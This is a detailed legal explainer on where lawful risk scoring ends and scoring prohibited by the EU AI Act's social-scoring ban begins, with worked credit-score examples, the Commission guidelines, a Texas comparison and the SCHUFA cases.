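# Where ordinary risk assessment ends and prohibited social scoring begins

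## What a score is and why the EU banned social scoring

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them better or worse according to the rating. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited some forms of social scoring by AI systems. Banks, insurers, employers, tax offices and welfare agencies score people every day, and the ban allows most of this scoring.

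The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, approved in February 2025, count rankings and labels as scores, as well as numbers. A system that labels some families "at risk" and leaves the rest unlabelled is therefore scoring all of them. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, but they are still the main official interpretation of the ban.

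The European Commission's guidelines treat two similar credit scores differently. In the first case, a lender uses an AI system to score a customer's creditworthiness from their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, then decides on a loan. The Commission considers this lawful as long as the data are relevant and the lender complies with consumer protection law. In the second case, a private credit agency bases the creditworthiness score on personal characteristics unrelated to borrowing, and the score determines whether someone gets a housing loan. The Commission lists this as an example of prohibited scoring. Both scores are meant to measure creditworthiness, and a person who does badly on either is refused the loan, so the score alone doesn't show whether the practice is lawful.

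### How a predictive score is built

Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* describes the usual scoring procedure, using credit as an example. A lender collects records of past borrowers: credit history, type of employment, professional experience, marital status, and whether they have a bank account. It compares people who repaid with people who did not to find the characteristics that distinguish them, then weights each characteristic by how strongly it is associated with repayment. The lender uses these weights to calculate a score from a new applicant's characteristics, and lends to applicants who score above a threshold it has chosen.

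For example, suppose a lender has 10,000 finished loans, of which 9,000 were repaid and 1,000 ended in default. Before the lender knows anything about a new applicant, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1, or 90%. Suppose 10% of the repayers had missed a phone bill in the year before the loan, against 40% of the defaulters. A missed bill is four times as common among defaulters, so it divides an applicant's odds by four. Suppose also that 60% of repayers had held a bank account for more than five years, against 30% of defaulters, so an old account doubles the odds. An applicant with a missed bill and an old account therefore has odds of 9 × ¼ × 2, which is 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The same applicant without the missed bill would have scored 96%.

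An applicant with a score of 82% gets the loan if the bank's threshold is 80% and is refused if it is 85%. No amount of data can settle which threshold is right, because that depends on how many bad loans the bank will accept to make good ones. The multiplication also assumes that the two characteristics are independent within each group, which is seldom exactly true, so real models correct for the overlap. Machine-learning systems use far more variables, and Genicot notes that many of these are traces of behaviour recorded by phones, computers and connected devices.

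This calculation is entirely about people who resemble the applicant. Of a hundred applicants who score 82%, about eighteen would default, but the score does not identify which ones. The EU's Court of Justice considered this reasoning in a 2023 case on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. By the European Commission's account, such scoring assumes that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics have behaved.

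If the score used late library books instead of the phone bill, and 10% of repayers and 40% of defaulters had returned books late, the sum would again give 82%, and the score would predict exactly as well as before. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes a municipality that rates its residents' trustworthiness on such things as overdue library books, too little volunteering and rubbish left out on the wrong day, and then withdraws benefits from those who rate badly. The Commission counts this as prohibited without asking whether the rating is accurate. Broadly, the ban depends on where the data came from and what happens to the person as a result of the score. Predictive power cannot separate lawful scores from prohibited ones, since a statistical link may exist between almost any two facts about a person.

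### Profiling and purpose limitation

European law dealt with scores long before the AI Act. In 1970 the French Ministry of Health designed GAMIN, a system meant to prevent disabilities in children. As Genicot describes it, the system combined health certificates that doctors filled in at routine check-ups with facts such as the parents' occupation, and picked out children at risk who might need medical or social assistance. Children from poor families were more likely to be labelled at risk, and the label could lead to compulsory referral to a special education programme. GAMIN used ordinary statistics, not AI. Protest against it helped bring about a 1978 French law under which no public or private decision assessing human behaviour could be based solely on an automated profile of the person.

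That rule is the precursor to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has wide exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome.

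The GDPR does not define a score. Its nearest term is profiling, which means any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. The Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that the credit agency's scoring was profiling. The European Commission adds that profiling by an AI system may also count as the kind of evaluation that the ban covers, if the ban's other conditions hold. The Commission's reading and Genicot's are not wholly independent, since Genicot reports having sent a draft to the officials writing the guidelines and that some of its statements went directly into them.

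The other relevant data protection rule is purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, using data from one area of life to produce a score for an unrelated area may well breach this rule, especially if the person could not have foreseen it. An organisation can breach purpose limitation without using AI or making anyone worse off, whereas the ban on social scoring applies only if an AI system's score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment for someone. A score that falls outside the ban can therefore still be unlawful under the GDPR.

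### The AI Act's levels and their dates

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels by risk. The overview page of the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices at the highest level, with social scoring third. The second level covers high-risk systems, which the Act allows subject to duties. The third carries lighter duties, mainly about transparency, and the many remaining uses carry few or none. These duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

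Much of everyday scoring falls into the high-risk category. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and Genicot adds insurance pricing and assessments of an offender's risk of reoffending. Once the rules apply, those responsible will have to manage risks, control data quality, document how the system works and ensure that humans can oversee it.

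Those rules do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The reasons in its preamble are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Together with the enforcement date that the Future of Privacy Forum gives, the timetable is now this:

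| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, social scoring among them |
| 2 August 2025 | Supervision and enforcement of those prohibitions |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law |

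The stand-alone group is the one that matters for scoring. It includes AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. So for nearly three years, the Act's ban applies without the high-risk duties for this group. A company whose credit model stays clear of the ban today has none of those duties, though data protection law and any sector-specific law still apply.

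The gap will last longer for some systems. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring model after December 2027 without ever taking on the duties. For systems meant for public authorities, the authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The ban has no equivalent grace period for existing systems.

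The delay also makes it harder to tell whether a given score is lawful. The European Commission expects that meeting the high-risk requirements will help keep a scoring system from becoming prohibited social scoring, since a company that has documented its data and assessed its effects on people's rights has already done much of the checking. Companies can skip that work until the end of 2027. Evans and Nance, in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, put the penalties for prohibited scoring at up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. It is unclear how readily authorities will impose them, and the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action over social scoring when it published its analysis.

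### China, and the picture of China

The clause that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 was narrower than the one in force. The standards body ETSI quoted it in *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* to ask for clarification. The proposed clause covered only scores of people's "trustworthiness" produced "by public authorities or on their behalf". Many Europeans then believed that China was building a system in which the state graded its citizens' character.

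The belief went back to 2014, when the Chinese government announced a Social Credit System. In the version that spread through Western media and politics, the state gave every citizen one score for everything they did and used it to decide everything they received. The AI Act does not mention China, but Genicot considers the connection explicit and cites Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, who said of social scoring in June 2023 that "China uses it to control individuals". That remark came two years after the proposal, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind in 2021. The choice of the word "trustworthiness" is rather better evidence. The European Commission's guidelines also describe a similar system, in which an imaginary government rates citizens on their social interactions, online activity, purchases and punctuality with bills, and makes it hard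 for those with low ratings to borrow, travel, rent or find work.

China has no national score for individuals. Its social credit system mostly concerns companies. Government agencies pool records of whether firms comply with regulations, act together against those that do not, and encourage banks to use the records when they lend. Some local governments have run voluntary scoring schemes in which residents can earn cheaper bus fares and park tickets, a waived library deposit or help caring for elderly relatives.

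The part that affects individuals most is the courts' blacklist of people who evade a judgment in bad faith, typically by not paying what a court has ordered. People on the list are not allowed to fly, take high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools. These restrictions carry over from one area of life to others, which is what worried Europeans. But a court adds people to the list because of a judgment, and no AI system has to evaluate them, so a European copy run the same way would probably fall outside the ban.

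### How private companies came under the ban

The first influential objection to the 2021 clause was that it was too narrow. It came two months after the proposal, in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They feared that the qualifications in the list of prohibited practices, including the restriction to public authorities and the vague conditions about people's treatment, would leave the list "meaningless in practice". They pointed out that private companies can do the same thing, since social media firms and cloud providers hold vast amounts of personal data and could use it to score people. They wanted the law to prohibit "any type of social scoring".

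The authorities did not say how a ban on any type of social scoring would affect ordinary credit scoring, and the answer depends on how one defines "social". ETSI had asked how anyone would establish that treatment was unjustified or disproportionate, and whether selected organisations, such as credit bureaus, would get exemptions.

The lawmakers met the authorities' main demand by extending the clause to private actors. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, did so in its version of November 2022, and the European Parliament did so in spring 2023.

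Between those two votes, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that tends to side with industry on technology regulation, objected to the ban's extension. Grady, in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, called the Chinese system a myth and cited a report commissioned in the United States that had found no case of an AI system deciding to punish a citizen. Grady also argued that companies already score people in ways that benefit their customers. The streaming site Twitch excludes users for offences committed offline. Match Group, which owns Tinder and other dating services, applies a ban on one service to the rest, even for conduct unrelated to dating. Gig workers depend on their ratings to attract clients, and online games use reputation systems to reward good behaviour. Grady argued that other EU law, in particular the Digital Services Act, already covers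 profiling by private firms, so a second ban would be "senseless".

Grady was closer to the truth about China than most of the lawmakers, although the word "myth" leaves out the debtors' blacklist. Some of Grady's commercial examples have held up better than others. The European Commission's guidelines place ordinary user ratings of drivers and hosts outside the ban, because they merely add up human opinions, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate people. The guidelines also let platforms profile users for safety if they use data relevant to that purpose and do not punish people out of proportion to what they did. Much of Grady's list therefore falls outside the ban. Twitch and Match Group are harder cases, because both involve people losing access to one setting for their conduct in another. Whether the ban covers them would depend partly on whether an AI system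 evaluates the user or staff simply act on a report. Grady's argument from existing law is the weakest, because the GDPR had long applied to private scoring and the data protection authorities that enforce it were themselves asking for more.

The final text of 2024 dropped both limits, so it applies to public and private actors alike and no longer uses the word "trustworthiness". Lawmakers also widened the characteristics covered from "known or predicted" to "known, inferred or predicted", so that what a system deduces about a person counts as well. Under Recital 31 in the preamble, the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose in line with EU and national law.

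Removing "trustworthiness" may have mattered as much as adding the private sector. With the word in place, a bank could have argued that an estimate of repayment does not measure character and so falls outside the clause. Without it, a repayment probability like the one calculated above can satisfy the opening words of the ban, as the Commission's treatment of SCHUFA confirms. Whether a score is lawful or prohibited then depends almost entirely on the two conditions on consequences. These concern whether the treatment takes place in a context unrelated to the data, and whether it is unjustified or disproportionate. Scholars disagree about how many scores those conditions prohibit.

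### The same words in Texas

Texas has since borrowed the EU's wording but kept the limit to government use that the EU dropped. The bill first introduced in the Texas Legislature repeated the EU's opening phrases almost word for word, including "over a certain period of time", but applied them only to use by a government entity. The version that passed, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the state code (Texas Legislature, 2025).

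The Texas law bars governmental entities from using or deploying an AI system that evaluates people on social behaviour or personal characteristics "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" or a similar valuation, if worse treatment results or may result. Much as in the EU, the treatment must be in an unrelated context, or be unjustified or disproportionate. Texas adds a third alternative, the infringement of any right under the federal or state constitution or under state or federal law. Such infringements were already unlawful, so the main effect of this addition is to attach the new law's penalties to them. Texas also omits the EU's phrase "over a certain period of time", so a single evaluation can be enough.

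In other respects the Texas rule is much narrower than the EU's. It does not bind banks, insurers, landlords or employers. It also does not stop a company from selling a scoring system to a city, whereas the EU prohibits putting such a system on the market. Hospital districts and public universities do not count as governmental entities, so a state university that scored its students would not be covered. Because the Texas rule requires intent, an agency could argue that it set out to detect fraud and never meant to assign anyone a social score, a defence that is not available under the EU text. It is unclear how well this defence would work, because the words "similar categorical estimation or valuation" could describe a fraud score quite well.

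Only the attorney general of Texas can sue under the act, and only after giving the violator 60 days' notice. If the violator fixes the violation in that time and confirms it in writing, the attorney general cannot sue. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it does not. People who believe that an agency has scored them unlawfully can file a complaint on the attorney general's website.

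## The legal test, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(c) bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time by their social behaviour, or by their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to people's behaviour, or both. A system that lacks any of the other elements is also outside the ban, even if it treats people badly.

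The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the clause element by element and give examples for most of the elements. The most useful example is a municipality that rates its residents' trustworthiness, because it involves every part of the test. The municipality counts lapses such as returning library books late or paying local taxes late. It withdraws benefits from the residents it considers less trustworthy, blacklists them, punishes them in other serious ways and monitors them more closely.

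The Commission delayed formally adopting the guidelines until they were available in every official EU language, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary on an Italian law site, dates the adoption to July 2025, and the Bundesnetzagentur dates the translations to 29 July. The Commission has not replaced the guidelines since. In December 2026 it published draft guidelines on the Act's newest bans, which concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) describes the draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, as a complement to the existing guidelines. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

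### What counts as an AI system

The ban applies when a provider first places a system on the EU market, when someone puts it into service, and whenever someone uses it. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that supplying a system for free counts as placing it on the market if it happens in the course of business. The company that sells the rating software to the municipality can therefore break the law before any resident has a score.

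The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or purely personal use, so it does not apply to someone who rates friends with an app at home. The ban does apply to open-source systems. BioDiritto notes that it can also reach general-purpose systems. Their providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses, and deployers must not bypass those safeguards. An official who pasted residents' records into a chatbot and asked it to rank the residents by trustworthiness would be using an AI system for scoring, even though nobody built the chatbot for that.

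Whether a simple scoring formula is an AI system is less clear. Under the Act's seven-part definition, an AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings through them. Most of these elements are easy to meet under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a separate and equally non-binding document. Adaptiveness is optional, so a model that never changes after training can still qualify. A system is autonomous enough if it produces a result that no human has exactly specified, even when a person types in every input. Nearly all scoring software meets these elements, so its classification depends mainly on whether it infers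 how to generate its outputs.

In the Commission's view, whether a system infers depends mainly on how it was built. A system infers if its developers used machine learning, in which software learns from data how to reach an objective. It also infers if they used a logic-based method, in which software reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. Software that only executes rules that people wrote does not infer.

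If councillors themselves decide to deduct two points for a late library book and five for a misplaced rubbish bag, and a spreadsheet adds up the points, the ban does not apply, even if the council then takes away people's benefits, because the spreadsheet is not an AI system. If the council instead gives a program ten years of records, with some residents marked as untrustworthy, and the program works out how many points to deduct for each lapse, that is machine learning. The ban would then apply, even if the resulting points table were identical to the one the councillors wrote.

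Many real scores fall between these cases. Logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, finds the weights that best fit past cases and adds them up as logarithms of the odds, or log-odds. In the earlier loan example, the starting odds of 9 to 1 become 2.20, a missed phone bill takes off 1.39, and an old bank account adds 0.69. The total, 1.50, converts back to odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%. A real regression would estimate the two weights together, but a clerk could still do the short sum on paper.

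The Commission's text does not make clear whether such a sum is an AI system. It excludes systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign of this. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system*, a law firm's summary, accordingly lists linear regression among the tools that are not AI systems. If that is right, a bank or a municipality could score people with a regression formula and stay outside the ban, regardless of what data it used or what it did with the result.

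There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The Commission's examples of excluded optimisation are software that speeds up weather models and software that allocates satellite bandwidth, neither of which assesses people. The Commission also excludes simple prediction systems, but its examples include guessing tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A formula that distinguishes between applicants by ten characteristics does more than report an average. Its weights come from past cases marked "repaid" or "defaulted", which fits the Commission's description of supervised learning, and one of the Commission's examples of supervised learning is fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. The Act also lists credit scoring as high-risk, which would have limited effect if the most familiar method of credit scoring were not AI.

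*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2025) criticises the guidelines as unclear, and on regression the criticism is fair. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and until it does, anyone who scores people with a regression formula would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

### Rating people over time

The Commission takes evaluation to involve some judgement about a person, while classification can simply sort people, for instance by age, sex or height. The ban covers both, so the municipality could not avoid it by renaming its ratings "resident categories".

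The ban protects only human beings, alone or in groups. If the municipality rated restaurants on how they dispose of their waste, it would normally be scoring legal entities, which are outside the ban. The Commission makes an exception where an organisation's score combines ratings of individuals and directly affects them, as when a school's score adds up the behaviour of its students. A score that changes a town's budget affects the residents only indirectly, so it is outside the ban. Ordinary user ratings are also outside the ban. They would come under it if, for example, a car-sharing platform combined passengers' star ratings with a driver's location history and used an AI system to predict which drivers would cause trouble, provided the ban's other conditions were met.

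The Commission reads "over a certain period of time" as describing the data, though the phrase could also describe the evaluation. A system that processes three years of library records in half a second therefore meets the condition. A one-off rating of data from a single, very specific context, such as an AI system's marking of one language test, does not. The Commission gives the example of a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors feed a system that estimates which migrants may try to abscond. The time element is present if the recordings span a period and the system evaluates particular people. The Commission also warns against circumvention, so a municipality that deleted its records every night and kept only a running total would presumably still meet the condition.

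The next element, social behaviour or personal characteristics, excludes even less. The Commission counts volunteering and cultural life, the payment of debts, how people use services, and their dealings with the police and other authorities as social behaviour. Personal characteristics include family situation, address, income, profession, health, debts and type of car. A known characteristic is one that the system receives as input and that someone can usually verify, such as the address in the municipal register. An inferred characteristic is one that a system, usually an AI system, has worked out from other information, for example that a resident has a new partner because the household's water use has doubled. A predicted characteristic is estimated from patterns that are not fully accurate, such as a 70% chance that the resident will pay next year's taxes late. All three kinds count,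 but the Commission suggests considering the difference between them when judging a score's accuracy and fairness, especially where the processing is opaque or the facts are hard to check.

It is hard to think of a score about a person that uses neither behaviour nor characteristics. *Recital 31* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a narrower set of systems, which draw on "multiple data points" about behaviour "in multiple contexts", but the article itself does not require this. The Commission says only that behavioural data usually come from several sources, so a score based on a single source could still be prohibited.

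### From the score to the treatment

The score must be a cause of the worse treatment. The Commission also accepts a plausible link to harm that has not happened yet, if the system is intended to produce that harm or is capable of producing it. A municipality that has bought the rating system can therefore be in breach before it withdraws anyone's benefits, and so can the seller.

The score need not be the only cause of the municipality's decision. Even if an official reads the file of every low-rated resident first, the Commission considers the ban applicable if the AI-generated score plays a "sufficiently important role" in the final decision. It uses the same phrase for the earlier step, in which the AI output must play a sufficiently important role in producing the score. If human assessors write most of the trustworthiness rating and the software only adds a small correction, the municipality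 can argue that an AI system did not produce the score.

The Commission gives no threshold for "sufficiently important", but an authority could check how often officials depart from the rating. Suppose the system flags 1,000 residents, and officials withdraw benefits from 950 of them after reading their files. The officials also read the files of 1,000 residents in otherwise similar circumstances whom the system did not flag, and withdraw benefits from 20. They are following the score, and their review changes very little. If the figures were 30 and 20, they would be deciding mostly on other grounds.

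The ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. The Commission relies on the SCHUFA judgment about credit scores for this point, and gives the example of a public authority that obtains a creditworthiness score from a specialist company. The ban binds both organisations, each within its own responsibilities, so a municipality could not shift its liability by buying ratings from a contractor.

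The ban covers both unfavourable and detrimental treatment. Unfavourable treatment means faring worse than others because of the score, and the Commission requires no proof of harm. Picking someone out for an extra fraud inspection is enough, even if the inspector finds nothing. Detrimental treatment means that the person suffers actual harm, as the residents do when their benefits stop. Since either is enough, most cases depend on the lower standard, unfavourable treatment. The treatment also does not have to be discrimination in the legal sense. For example, the ban protects people who return books late, although they are not a protected group under EU discrimination law.

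Rewards can also count, because a preference for some people implies less favourable treatment of the others. The Commission mentions employment support and priority for housing or resettlement. If 400 households apply for 100 municipal flats and the municipality puts keen volunteers at the front of the queue, everyone else waits longer, whether the municipality calls this a bonus or a penalty.

The Commission says the ban does not cover an online shopping platform that uses AI to identify customers with a strong purchase history and few returns, and lets them return goods faster or get a refund without sending the goods back. It reasons that these privileges reward good behaviour in a justified and proportionate way, and that other customers can still use the standard returns process. Those customers are treated worse than the favoured ones, but the platform falls outside the ban because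 that treatment is proportionate.

### Unrelated contexts

One of the two alternative conditions concerns whether the treatment happens in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Library records, for example, come from the library but affect how the welfare office treats the resident.

Whether two contexts are unrelated depends on the case. The Commission weighs the purpose of the evaluation and the contexts the data came from, and looks for an apparent connection between them. It also treats contexts as unrelated when the use of data leads to generalised surveillance. It expects most prohibited cases to violate data protection law and go against people's reasonable expectations. For example, few residents would expect borrowing a novel to affect their rent support.

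Under the Act, the test is whether the contexts are related, but the Commission's examples depend mostly on whether the data are relevant. The Commission says police may combine data about people's behaviour from several contexts if the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the treatment is justified under criminal and police law, although the Act's separate ban on some kinds of crime prediction still applies. A company that checks customers for fraud may use their transactions, their history with the company and other objectively relevant sources. Medical software may combine health data from various sources to diagnose a patient. In each case data move between contexts, but the Commission does not treat those contexts as unrelated. Relevance presumably requires more than a correlation, since otherwise any fact that improved a prediction would qualify.

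By contrast, the Commission gives a national tax authority's AI tool as an example of a prohibited practice. The tool checks every tax return to select some for closer inspection. It uses income, property, cars and data on family members, all of which the Commission accepts as relevant, but it also uses taxpayers' social habits and internet connections. So a few unrelated variables can make an otherwise acceptable model prohibited, and a company does not solve the problem by removing most of its doubtful data. How much influence the unrelated variables must have is unclear. If leaving them out would change the selection of only one return in ten thousand, it would be odd to say that they led to anyone's inspection.

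Relevance can also be interpreted broadly. The Commission allows authorities to use data on people's behaviour in refugee camps, such as their compliance with the rules, in decisions about resettlement or employment. It considers the data relevant if the authorities follow the procedures in EU migration law. It does not explain why obedience in a camp should bear on someone's suitability for a job, and a refugee could reasonably object that the connection is weak.

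### Unjustified or disproportionate treatment

The other condition applies even when all the data are relevant. The authority weighs the severity of the treatment, including its interference with the person's fundamental rights, against the gravity of what they did. It also checks whether the treatment serves a legitimate aim, without which it is unjustified. The Commission says the assessment should consider all the circumstances, including ethical principles of fairness and social justice, and any sector law that sets criteria or procedures for the treatment. These broad terms leave a great deal to the authority's judgement.

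The municipality's treatment of residents is clearly disproportionate, because an overdue book costs the library little and the benefits may pay for a family's food. The Commission uses the municipality to illustrate this condition, but the ratings also seem to meet the unrelated-context condition, and a system can meet both.

Child protection is a better test of proportionality because the aim is obviously legitimate. The Commission describes a public agency that profiles families to find children at risk early. The system considers the parents' mental health, their unemployment, and their social behaviour in several contexts. The agency inspects families with high scores and takes children away, sometimes after minor lapses such as a few missed doctors' appointments or a traffic fine. The Commission classes this as disproportionate treatment. Removing a child is among the most serious things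 a state can do to a family, and lapses this minor don't justify it.

The wording of this condition fits scores of behaviour better than scores of characteristics, because a person's age, address or marital status has no gravity for an authority to measure. One solution is to treat any serious penalty for a characteristic alone as disproportionate. Another is to ask only whether the treatment is justified, which makes the purpose of the score and the relevance of the data decisive again. The second fits the Commission's examples better, since the Commission accepts credit decisions that depend on income.

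### Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose

Recital 31 protects lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose, but a recital explains a law and cannot create an exception by itself. The Commission therefore treats Recital 31 as a guide to the ban's two conditions. A score is outside the ban if it is lawful, serves a specific purpose, uses data from a related context, and leads only to treatment that is justified and proportionate. Such a score would not meet the ban's conditions even without the recital.

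The recital still adds something, mainly through the words "specific purpose". Deciding whether someone can repay a loan and keeping the streets clean are both specific purposes. Rating trustworthiness in general is hard to classify as one, because it has no natural end and almost any fact about a person could seem relevant.

When a sector law lists the data that an assessment may use, lawmakers have already decided which facts are relevant to the assessment's purpose, so the scorer does not have to argue for their relevance. EU consumer credit law, for example, points lenders to income, expenses and other financial circumstances and rules out information from social networks. The Commission takes the same approach to checks against money laundering. The Commission says that compliance with such a law "may" keep a practice outside the ban, as long as the law also ensures that the treatment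 is justified and proportionate.

National laws must comply with EU law, so the municipality could not make its system lawful by passing a by-law that declares library books relevant to housing benefit. A landlord or a dating site has no detailed list of permitted data to follow, so it has to justify every variable it uses.

The Commission also places targeted advertising outside the ban if it uses relevant data, such as users' preferences, and follows consumer, data protection and digital services law. The advertising must also not lead to treatment out of proportion to what users did, such as exploitative price differences. An advertiser may guess from someone's browsing that they like hiking and show them boots, but it risks falling under the ban if it guesses that they are desperate for a loan and raises the price.

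A practice that breaks some other law cannot rely on the recital, but that alone does not make it prohibited social scoring. The Commission points out that a company's scoring can fall outside the ban and still breach EU law on unfair commercial practices by misleading consumers or distorting their choices.

### The municipality, one change at a time

The Commission does not say how the municipality could make its system lawful. The versions below change one fact at a time, and each keeps the earlier changes. In every version, an AI system trained on past records produces the score.

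| Version | Data | What happens to residents with low scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Commission's example | Library books, volunteering, rubbish, local taxes | They lose benefits and come under closer surveillance | Prohibited |
| 2. A milder consequence | The same | They wait longer for a parking permit | Prohibited |
| 3. Fewer data | Rubbish only | They wait longer for a parking permit | Prohibited |
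| 4. A related consequence | Rubbish only | They pay a €1,000 surcharge for one misplaced bag | Prohibited |
| 5. A proportionate consequence | Rubbish only | They get a reminder, then a visit from an inspector | Outside the ban |

In the second version the treatment is mild and arguably proportionate. But a library book has no apparent connection to parking, and a longer wait is unfavourable treatment even if nobody comes to harm. Giving residents with high scores their permits faster would have the same effect, because permits are limited and the others would wait longer.

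In the third version, the data and the consequence still belong to different parts of life. This version is the most likely to tempt a careful official, because the municipality has dropped the data that look worst and kept an accurate record of a real nuisance. In the fourth version, the data and the consequence both concern waste collection, but the measure fails because the surcharge is too high. Whether a €100 surcharge would pass is a matter of judgement, and a by-law with a fixed scale of charges would help the municipality's case.

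The fifth version has a specific purpose, related data and mild consequences. The municipality may also fine people, but only for an actual offence that an inspector has established. Fining residents because the system predicted that they would leave rubbish out next month would be disproportionate, since they would have done nothing yet. Predicting such minor offences to plan inspections also falls outside the separate ban on crime prediction, because the Bundesnetzagentur lists predictions of administrative offences among that ban's exceptions.

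The municipality could use the other data in separate systems. The library could predict which borrowers will forget their books and send them an early reminder, and the tax office could do the same for people likely to pay late. Volunteering data is harder to use this way, because nobody has a duty to volunteer and it is hard to see how not volunteering could justify worse treatment. The municipality could lawfully keep all of these scores separate, but if it combined them into one rating and acted on it, the system would again be close to the first version.

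### Who has to justify the score

When an authority checks a scoring system, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer to show that the practice is legitimate and justified. They have to explain how the system works and where its data come from. They have to show that they collected the data lawfully, that the system processes only data related to the context of the score, that it performs as intended, and that any worse treatment is justified and proportionate.

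The software company and the municipality each answer for their own part. In the fifth version, the company could show which data the model learned from and how well it predicts misplaced rubbish, and the municipality could show what its staff do with a low score. The Commission says that appropriate safeguards in a system's design and operation help to keep it outside the ban. A municipality that cannot find out which data its supplier used is in a weak position, even if the data were harmless.

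The article does not assign the burden of proof, and non-binding guidelines cannot impose one on a court. The Commission's rule is about inspections by market surveillance authorities, which the member states appoint. A resident who sued the municipality would probably depend on national rules of evidence. EUbusiness reports that people can enforce the Act's newest bans directly in court as well as complain to the authorities, and the same should be true of the ban on social scoring, which is in the same article. For most residents a complaint would be the better choice, because the authority can ask the municipality for the explanation that they could not easily get themselves.

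## Credit scores and the data that may go into them

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, collects records of how people handle credit, calculates how likely each person is to pay, and sells the result to banks, phone companies and shops. It does not lend money itself. It was founded in 1927, and by the 1970s, according to Genicot, it held almost 22 million files, covering about 80% of the country's working population. Since 2023, two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and one by Germany's highest civil court have changed what people can demand after a bad score.

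### When a score is itself a decision

The first case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete any wrong entries. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a business secret. When the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, she took the state to court in Wiesbaden.

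Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it did not seem to cover cases like this one. SCHUFA could point out that it had only supplied a probability. The bank had made the decision, but had not calculated the score and could not explain it.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in case C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score automatically is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, in the judges' words, which Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes, there would be "a lacuna in legal protection". They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains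 in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

People who are refused a loan can therefore turn to SCHUFA as well as to the bank. If the bank relied strongly on the score, SCHUFA needs one of Article 22's exceptions, and even then the person can ask for human review and contest the result. They have no right to a loan, though, and their rights against SCHUFA depend on how the bank uses the score. A score of 85.96% is a decision if the bank refuses everyone below 90%, but only one piece of information if an employee reads the whole file and often lends to people with lower scores. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU therefore left the Wiesbaden court to establish whether the score had determined this refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied and SCHUFA had met its terms.

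### What a credit bureau must explain

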